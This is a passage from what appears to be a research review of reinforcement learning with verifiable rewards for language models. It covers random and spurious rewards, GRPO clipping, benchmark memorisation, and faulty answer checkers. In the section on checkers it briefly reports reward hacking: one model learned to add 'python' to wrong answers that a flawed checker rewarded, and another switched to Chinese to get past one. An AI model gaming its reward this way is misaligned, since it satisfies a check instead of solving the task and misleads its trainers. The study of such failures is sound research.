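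The cause of the first run's early overfitting is uncertain. The model had much more to learn about Dafny than about mathematics, and 618 prompts may have been too few. Tan also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Either factor could make it easier to improve on particular training prompts than on the task as a whole, but the thesis does not test them separately.

Repetition can also do harm that average accuracy does not show. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined pass@k for large k. Once a problem has produced a correct rollout, more training on it adds almost nothing to pass@k, because enough attempts would have solved it anyway. The extra training also narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can put other problems out of its reach, though pass@1 may still rise. Wang and colleagues reported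 only single-attempt accuracy, so their scores do not show whether a million rollouts on one problem had this effect.

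## Training with random rewards and with wrong answers in the key

In the experiments with one problem, a reward for any readable answer produced most of the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much correct answers matter when there are thousands of problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, a large collection of maths problems, and changed only the rule for giving the reward. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 29.1 points when the reward went to correct answers and by 21.4 points when a coin toss decided it.

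| A rollout earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, from 49.4% |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| its answer matches a stored answer known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 points |
| it contains an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

For the wrong answers in the third row, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. They suggest that rewarding these answers helped because many were close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound, and because a rollout had to reach a readable answer before it could match one.

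Neither reason applies to random rewards. The probability of reward hardly mattered, since values of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001 all eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain any reward, or about one group in each batch of 64 prompts. At a probability of zero the model did not change, as follows from the arithmetic of GRPO.

Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gained little from random rewards or got worse, and OLMo 2 improved clearly only with correct answers. Qwen also gained less from random rewards on newer test problems. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by between −0.4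 and +4.5 points.

### The habit that training strengthened

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a Python program in the middle of a solution. It cannot run the program, so it also writes a predicted output. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained code. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Correct rewards also raised it at first, but it fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

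Shao and colleagues tested whether code caused the improvement by making the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no useful habit of writing code. Training with a reward only for using the word "python" also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models but did little for the others.

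Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing "python", the reward for a boxed answer stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised MATH-500 scores as much as before. They mention avoiding repetition as another habit that training can easily strengthen.

The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the same group, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the model gained from random rewards. A gain of about 20 points on this benchmark can therefore come just from moving the model away from its default way of answering.

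### Whether clipping explains the gain

GRPO compares rollouts within a group, so when rewards are assigned by coin toss, every rollout's weight is zero when averaged over the tosses. If most of the rewarded rollouts are correct, most of the penalised ones are too, so rewarding mostly correct rollouts does not explain why random rewards help.

Shao and colleagues looked for the missing signal in clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Their software collected 1,024 rollouts and made eight updates from them. After the first update, the model being trained was no longer quite the model that had written the rollouts. For each token, let

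R = the token's probability under the current model / its probability under the model that wrote it.

Clipping cancels the push on a token in a positively weighted rollout once R is above 1.2, and in a negatively weighted one once R is below 0.8. With random weights, the pushes that remain have the average

- μ∇R if R is below 0.8,
- 0 if R is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- −μ∇R if R is above 1.2.

Here ∇R is the direction that makes the token more likely, and μ is a positive number, about 0.48 for coin tosses in groups of 16. Clipping therefore pushes tokens back toward their old probabilities, but it can only push very likely tokens up. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, while a token that starts at 0.02 only has to pass 0.024. Shao and colleagues argue that this makes the model concentrate on what it already tends to write,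 which helps if those tendencies are good.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but in their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

The strongest objections come from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs on the same Qwen model, clipping affected about one token in a thousand. They calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the rest of the update averages to zero, while a small correction that is always in the same direction can add up over many updates. Their stronger evidence is that runs without clipping often improved and runs with clipping sometimes got worse.

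The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions. Shao and colleagues also found that some unclipped runs reached high accuracy and others did not, depending on the random seed. Two of their three ways of avoiding clipping changed the batch size, which cut the number of updates to an eighth and gave the model less opportunity to change. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could rise both with clipping, which made the model's outputs less varied, and without it, which made them more varied. The gain therefore does not require the outputs to become less varied.

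### Whether the model had seen the test

Contamination would explain why the gains were largest on old benchmarks. If the model had already memorised the problems and solutions in MATH-500, training on DeepScaleR would only need to make it start reproducing them.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized benchmark problems by showing them only the beginning of each one. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a related general-purpose model, completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7, while Llama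 made up a different question.

On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, newer than the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered 2.0%. This control shows that Qwen is not simply good at guessing how maths problems continue, and the evidence that it had seen much of MATH-500 is strong.

Whether this memory caused the gains from random rewards is a separate question. To test it, Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. It combines whole numbers up to 100, along with their fractions, squares and cubes, in expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

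45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592.

Models almost never match such an answer to the last digit, so a reward of 1 or 0 would seldom give them anything to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward for the correct-answer runs. For an answer a and a stored answer b,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 to the problem above earns almost 1. An answer of 8500 loses the whole first half because it is off by more than 1, but very little of the second because it is within about 1%, so it earns about 0.495.

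Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems of either five or ten steps and tested on 300 others of the same length. Only rewards for accurate answers gave steady, lasting gains. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers gave small, unstable gains at best, and these faded on the ten-step problems. An inverted reward, which favoured bad answers, quickly ruined the model's performance.

This result shows that random rewards do not make Qwen better at mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence that contamination caused the improvement on MATH-500, because the two tests differ in other ways. A change of habit may not help much with long decimal arithmetic, especially when the model cannot run the code it writes. The correct reward was also graded, while the random one was either 1 or 0, so the two rewards differed in form as well as accuracy.

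In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorized answers inside the model by comparing the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on misleading rewards using Shao and colleagues' method. On MATH-500, the trained version assigned higher probability to the memorized answers than the original did, but lower probability to the full text. Llama did not show this split. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and several methods suggested that Qwen begins to retrieve an answer at layers 18 to 20.

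Yan and colleagues then restored parts of those three layers to their original values and tested the model on MATH-500 problems that it had got wrong before training and right afterwards. Accuracy on these problems fell from 98% to 86%, but it barely changed on problems that the model had solved all along. The original model scored 78% on the same subset in this test, so restoring these parts removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% whatever they did to these layers.

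A more selective test gives a smaller estimate. Yan and colleagues suppressed the relevant neurons only on prompts that a detector flagged as memorised. The model then failed 19 of the 128 MATH-500 problems that had changed from wrong to right. The detector flagged none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench problems.

These interventions support a role for memory but leave most of the improvement unexplained. One result also fits poorly with the contamination account. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on MinervaMath from 88% to 72%, a larger drop than on MATH-500. Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but in Wu and colleagues' test Qwen could complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each. The layers may therefore also hold something other than memorised answers.

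### The same rollouts given to two models

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how often the model is already right. In a group of G rollouts with n correct ones, an accurate reward would give the correct ones a total weight of n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. Under a coin toss their total averages zero, so the expected loss is

n(G − n)/G, with a variance of n(G − n)/(4G).

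With 8 of 16 rollouts correct, the loss is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, the loss is 1.75 and the variance is 0.44. Random rewards should therefore disturb a strong model less, which fits the smoother training curves that Chen and colleagues saw for models with high accuracy. But the formula gives the same values for 2 correct rollouts as for 14, so to distinguish weak models from strong ones, Chen and colleagues need a further argument about which kinds of marking error dominate. The analysis can explain why a strong model suffers less harm, but not why it improves, because the average weight on correct rollouts is zero for every model.

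Chen and colleagues' best evidence is that the effect also occurs outside Qwen. A Llama model previously trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, though the run later broke down. They acknowledge that both the underlying Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't show whether the gain came from the model's strength or its memory of the benchmark. To separate the two, they rely on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which gained little although it may be contaminated too.

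Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effects of a model's strength and the quality of its rollouts. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B. One was from the end of pre-training, the long first stage of training on mostly web text. The other was saved slightly later, after training on five billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text. Each version generated a set of rollouts. The researchers then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards, repeated every combination 16 times, and tested the trained models on newly generated word problems.

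| Version that wrote the rollouts | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more than the earlier one from either set of rollouts. Both versions received the same texts and rewards, so the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident cannot explain the difference. Better rollouts also helped, so Chen and colleagues' account may still be partly right. Contamination cannot explain gains on newly generated problems.

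Random rewards can lead a model to a much better way of answering, but they do so unreliably. The averages therefore matter more here than the best runs. One run went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across the 16 runs with that combination was 4.5 points, so most of them gained far less.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained a later OLMo checkpoint with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the maths problem. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The training set with the instruction contained no problems or answers, so the improvement must have come from what the model already knew about carrying out such an instruction.

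Mao and colleagues use random rewards to measure how much a model can improve. Early in pre-training, OLMo hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. Once OLMo began training on the selected text, random rewards sometimes worked too. A checkpoint's accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor predictor of how much it could improve. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

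None of the three explanations covers all the results. Memorisation probably inflated the gains on MATH-500, and clipping may have favoured behaviours the model already had in some runs. In all the results, the model was already capable of better answers than it usually gave.

### Random rewards on narrow and broad prompts

The habits that training can strengthen also depend on the prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 maths prompts from DeepScaleR or 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with chatbots. They made a similar comparison with OLMo 3, using 100 maths prompts and 10,000 mixed ones.

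The researchers conclude that random rewards on prompts from one narrow subject can improve a model in that subject if it already gives the right answers a high probability. On broad prompts, random rewards made the outputs more random and damaged the model's abilities. The researchers argue that a model trained on a narrow set keeps sampling the same kind of response, so random rewards often go to useful responses, while on a broad set they go to many unrelated behaviours with no common direction.

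The narrow and broad sets differ in both size and variety, so the comparison alone doesn't show which one matters. Shao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on a much bigger collection that was all mathematics, which suggests that variety matters rather than size. A dataset's subject can therefore contribute even when its answers contribute nothing, because prompts that all call for worked mathematics make the model practise it.

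### Wrong answers in the key

Real answer keys are mostly right, and their errors are of two kinds. A false positive is a reward for a wrong output, and a false negative is a missing reward for a correct one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong outputs earn the reward and a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones do not, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong outputs is

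J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, correct outputs earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J, the difference between them, is 0.7. If a coin toss decides the reward, J is zero. An analysis by Rad and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, predicts that when errors are random, the model learns at a speed proportional to J and gets worse if J is negative.

The formula assumes that errors fall at random on correct and wrong outputs. A wrong entry in an answer key affects every rollout for its problem, and the harm depends on whether the model ever gives the stored answer. Suppose the right answer is 15 but the key has 12, and five of eight rollouts end in 15, two in 12 and one in 9. GRPO gives the two rollouts that match the key a weight of +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so it pushes the model away from the right answer.

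A wrong stored answer that the model never gives makes the problem useless for training but doesn't teach the model anything false. The experiments on the sail problem fit this pattern, since a wrong stored answer that the model sometimes gave did more harm than one it never gave.

Zhu and Kang tested wrong answers that the model could itself produce in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing 10% of the labels with the model's own wrong answers lowered the average score on five maths benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. These results are compatible with those of Shao and colleagues, although the paper's title seems to contradict their emphasis on how much a model gains from wrong answers. Both studies found that a fully wrong key led to lower scores on MATH-500 than a correct one,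 by 9.0 points in Zhu and Kang's study and 5.0 points in Shao and colleagues'. A model that starts from a low score can improve a great deal with wrong labels and still do worse than it would have with correct ones.

Zhu and Kang also found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent answer. Experiments on noise can therefore contain less noise than intended.

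Random errors produce less consistent results. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, while training without errors brought it to 75.85%. At 50% it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues reversed individual rewards at random, and scores fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model and without clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so their setup may account for part of the drop.

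Plesner and colleagues trained models to write code and found that errors in individual rewards did more harm than errors covering whole groups. Reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. The way GRPO calculates weights may explain the difference. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, so the group does not change the model. Reversing only one reward gives that correct rollout a weight of −2.65. Individual errors also affect more groups, since a 10% error rate puts at least one error in 57% of groups of eight.

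These studies don't establish a single tolerable rate of wrong answers in the key. Most of the figures suggesting that wrong answers do little harm come from Qwen models, which can improve on MATH-500 even when the rewards are random.

### Correct answers that the checker rejects

Even with a perfect answer key, a checker can produce false negatives by failing to recognise answers equivalent to those in the key. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept in mathematics are correct, but that the checkers accept, on average, only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct.

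Another audit tested four configurations of common checkers on mathematically identical rewrites of stored answers. They accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, trivial differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it should have handled.

A checker that doesn't recognize equivalent answers gives a negative weight to correct reasoning that ends in "0.5" whenever the key contains "1/2" and another rollout in the group ends in "1/2". The model can then earn more reward by changing its notation without improving its mathematics. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English. If the model never uses the accepted form, it gets no training signal from the problem. In one study, repairing the false negatives raised the final score moderately, from 51.82% to 54.46%.

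False positives are rarer in answer-matching checkers but can do much more damage if the model learns what triggers them. Egashira and colleagues built arithmetic tasks with a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A trigger is harmful when it earns more reward than solving the problem and the model produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. Test suites for programs are more prone to false positives because they can accept incorrect code.

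### How much of a gain to credit to the dataset

The gain attributed to a dataset depends on the baseline, which is usually the model's test score before training. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. That gain was only 7.7 points larger than the gain from random rewards on the same problems, and 2.0 points larger than the gain from rewarding the model's own most common answers. These differences are rough estimates of what the correct answers added, because different rewards can improve a model in different ways.

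A convincing claim about the answers in a dataset therefore needs a control run on the same prompts with random or format-only rewards. It also needs test problems newer than the model, since neither control can show that the model had already memorized the answers. Results on a second family of models would also help. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

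Training with accurate rewards can raise a model's ordinary performance above the best of its earlier attempts. Wu and colleagues tested this on RandomCalculation, whose problems the Qwen model could not have memorised. Before training, they recorded the model's best reward among 16 attempts at each problem. After training with accurate rewards, its ordinary attempts scored higher than that. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved with accurate rewards, but it never exceeded the best of its own 16 earlier attempts.

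## Whether the starting model can already produce the answer

GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples, so learning depends at first on how often the starting model produces output that earns a reward. Clay and colleagues tested this by raising or lowering a model's probability of writing one particular sentence, then running reinforcement learning with a reward for that sentence alone.

### One sentence as the whole task

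The sentence was a 14-word film quotation that begins "life is like a box of chocolates". Clay and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of four Qwen models to change the probability of producing it. To raise the probability, they trained one copy on the sentence in 20% of cases and on other film quotations in the rest. To lower it, they reversed the training objective for the other copy. In reinforcement learning, a rollout that contained the sentence earned 1, minus up to 0.5 for extra words, and every other rollout earned 0. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained the sentence before and after reinforcement learning.

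| Model | Raised copy | Unaltered model | Lowered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The unaltered Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made almost no progress for about 40 steps and then quickly learned the sentence. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48%. Clay and colleagues call its run a complete failure, and its reward curve stayed near zero, but it scored 10.0% on their final test, about twenty times its starting rate. The models that started at 0.00%, including the largest one, never improved.

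Comparing Qwen2-7B with Qwen3-1.7B doesn't isolate the effect of starting probability, because the models also differ in size and generation. Copies fine-tuned to have a higher starting probability are better evidence. After fine-tuning raised Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability from 0.48% to 14%, training with the same reward brought the model to 98.7%.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

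| Starting probability | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 1,024 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 20 |
| 3.5% | 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | 85 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 99% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 10% | about 30,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

This arithmetic probably explains the plateau. Each rewarded success makes the next one slightly more likely, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. A model with a 0.5% success rate needs seven times as many rollouts as one with a 3.5% rate to collect the same number of successes, and the run may end before learning speeds up. A longer run might therefore have moved the boundary between 0.5% and 3.5%.

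### Partial credit on a competition problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from AIME 2025. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). In the allowed range, 3x + 2y = 0 has 67 solutions and 4x − 3y = 0 has 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

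They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this one problem, again with a raised and a lowered copy, and compared two rewards. One gave 1 for the answer 117 and 0 otherwise. The other gave partial credit, with a second language model checking each rollout for five steps:

- setting up a correct method, such as factoring: 0.05
- finding how x and y are related: 0.05
- applying the limits of −100 and 100: 0.10
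- counting the solutions correctly for at least one case: 0.15
- noticing that both cases include (0, 0): 0.25

The correct answer still earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. Rollouts lost credit for repeating the same reasoning or for not putting the answer in a box. Later steps earned more credit so that the model would not learn to just repeat the easy ones.

| Share of 128 samples that were correct | Raised copy | Unaltered model | Lowered copy |
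|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After reward for the answer only | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After partial credit | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Partial credit lets GRPO compare rollouts even when all eight in a group are wrong. A rollout that completes the first three steps earns 0.20 and one that completes only the first earns 0.05, so training favours the better attempt.

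The partial reward for the film quotation used edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If D is the distance between the output and the target, and L is the length of the longer text, the reward is 1 − D/L. An output that stops after "chocolates" has 32 of the 68 characters and earns 0.47. This reward brought Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%, compared with 10.0% under the stricter one. But a near match earns almost as much as an exact one, and the raised copy of the same model ended up writing the exact sentence less often than under the stricter reward.

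Clay and colleagues conclude that detailed rewards can teach a model behaviour it almost never showed before. Their results support this for behaviour that started at rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, but not for behaviour that started at zero, because the unaltered Qwen3-8B and all the lowered copies stayed at zero even with partial credit. On the AIME problem, the lowered copy's average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most a rollout can earn without answering 117. It had apparently relearned the steps but still could not give the answer. The partial-credit reward also required someone to work out the solution beforehand, so it contained much more information than an answer key with only the number 117.

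The answer-only run stalled at 10.2%, although the model started at 3.9%, slightly above the rate from which Qwen2-7B learned the quotation almost perfectly. The rarity of correct answers at the start therefore doesn't fully explain the stall. A possible reason is that every success on the quotation is the same string of words, while correct solutions to a maths problem differ, so reinforcing one solution may do little for the others.

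### The coverage principle

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical account of what a starting model needs. Suppose π is a reference policy that writes good outputs and π̂ is the starting model. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

for a random prompt x and an output y drawn from the reference policy. It is the share of the reference policy's outputs that the starting model writes at least N times less often than the reference does. A low value means good coverage.

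Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with solution A 90% of the time and solution B 10% of the time, while the model writes A 1% of the time and B 0.001% of the time. The ratio of the reference policy's probability to the model's is 0.9/0.01 = 90 for A and 0.1/0.00001 = 10,000 for B. At N = 100, only B counts as poorly covered, so the coverage profile is 0.1. The profile is 1 at N = 50, where both solutions count as poorly covered, and 0 when N is above 10,000, where neither does.

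Chen and colleagues connect this quantity to best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest reward. They prove that when the number of samples is proportional to N, the reward lost compared with the reference policy is of the same order as Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. In the example, the worst case is a checker that accepts only B. The reference policy then earns 0.1 on average, but a few hundred samples from the model would almost never contain B.

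A model that predicts text better on average does not always have better coverage. The usual measure of average fit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL, is the mean of log(π/π̂), and a mean can hide a few good outputs that the model has almost ruled out. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, KL kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. They prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N of at least e.

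With a KL of 2, this bound guarantees a coverage profile of 0.1 only when N reaches about 1.3 billion. The bound is usually far too pessimistic, because KL tends to grow with output length. The paper's main theorem shows that training on next-token prediction improves coverage faster than KL, without the same dependence on length.

The proof about best-of-N doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. For methods such as GRPO, Chen and colleagues write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch. Success on easier problems could therefore make a solution to a harder one common enough to sample, even if coverage was poor at the start. In most cases, researchers can't measure the coverage profile directly because they don't know the reference policy's probabilities, so they usually measure pass@k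 instead.

### Whole outputs and final answers

Pass@k and the coverage profile measure different things. The profile concerns whole outputs, including all the reasoning, while pass@k in mathematics usually depends only on the final answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that end in it:

P(a | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over every output y that ends in a.

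A model may give each solution a tiny probability and still be right half the time, because many different texts lead to the same answer. It may also reach the answer without a sound solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. GRPO has a success to reward only if at least one sampled attempt reaches the correct answer, and whether that reward reinforces sound reasoning depends on how the attempt reached it.

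### Gains at one attempt, losses at many

The best-known evidence that RLVR only elicits existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

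Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

Guessing could inflate the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case. These samples are small, but they indicate that the starting models were not just guessing. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass every test by luck.

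Yue and colleagues also asked whether the starting model would have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)),

for an output of T tokens. A perplexity of 2 is what results if the model gives every token a probability of one half. The starting model found the trained model's solutions about as predictable as the more predictable of its own. This test used only two AIME problems, and an average over many tokens can hide one or two decisive steps that the starting model would hardly ever take.

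Unlike RLVR, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, presumably because those solutions contained methods the smaller model lacked. RLVR also did not make the model reliable on many problems that it could already solve occasionally. On held-out problems, each of six RLVR algorithms produced a model whose pass@1 was more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256.

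### Counting problems gained and lost

An average pass@k does not show which problems a model has gained or lost, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models problem by problem in *The Invisible Leash?*. They note that a language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible output possible. In practice, it matters whether a correct answer turns up in a realistic number of samples.

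One of their tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the ProRL project had trained for much longer than usual. For each problem, they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 samples from the model before and after that training.

| Problems | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

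After training, the model failed on 175 problems it had solved before and solved 48 new ones. Chance alone can make a rarely solved problem look lost or gained, but it would do so about equally in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. Wu and colleagues describe the pattern as an invisible leash that keeps the trained model close to what the starting model could do.

The losses and gains are closer when measured as shares of the problems that could be lost or gained. The trained model failed on 6.8% of the 2,563 problems the starting model had solved, and it solved 5.7% of the 841 the starting model had failed. As Wu and colleagues point out, a comparison that begins with a strong model leaves little room for discovery.

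The effects of training also varied by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, though the starting and trained models both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, training raised the success rate from 4% to 28% with one attempt but lowered it from 40% to 30% with 1,024 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the trained model had a higher success rate than the starting model at every number of attempts tested.

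A rise from 12% to 96% is a large improvement for someone who takes one answer per question, whether or not the ability is new. Loss of coverage matters more when a user can check many attempts or when the model will be trained further.

### The argument from longer training

One criticism of this evidence, repeated in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), is that researchers often end training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new methods. The ProRL project argued that longer training lets a model solve some problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

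*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports, however, that simply continuing one long run caused a sharp drop in programming scores. The researchers recovered by resetting the optimiser and the reference model, which is the earlier version that the training penalty keeps the policy close to. The reset lets the policy move further from where it began.

Wu and colleagues' results only partly support this reply, since the ProRL model gained the ability to solve some problems but lost it for a larger number. In another run, which lasted 300 steps, pass@256 on an olympiad benchmark fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 it rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through, then fell to 66.7% by the end. Longer training can therefore also undo early gains.

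### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do every step of a solution without ever having combined the steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine such steps. The study used newly invented functions that transform strings of text, so the model could not have been trained on them before, and first taught the model each function separately. After reinforcement learning on combined functions, the model could work out g(f(x)) for combinations it had not been trained on. The skill extended to chains of more than two functions, and to a different task if the model could already do that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

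In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues explain that training on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. They also argue that starting models catch up at large k mainly on tasks they could already do fairly well. There is little new to learn on such tasks, so pass@k curves on them are weak evidence about harder tasks.

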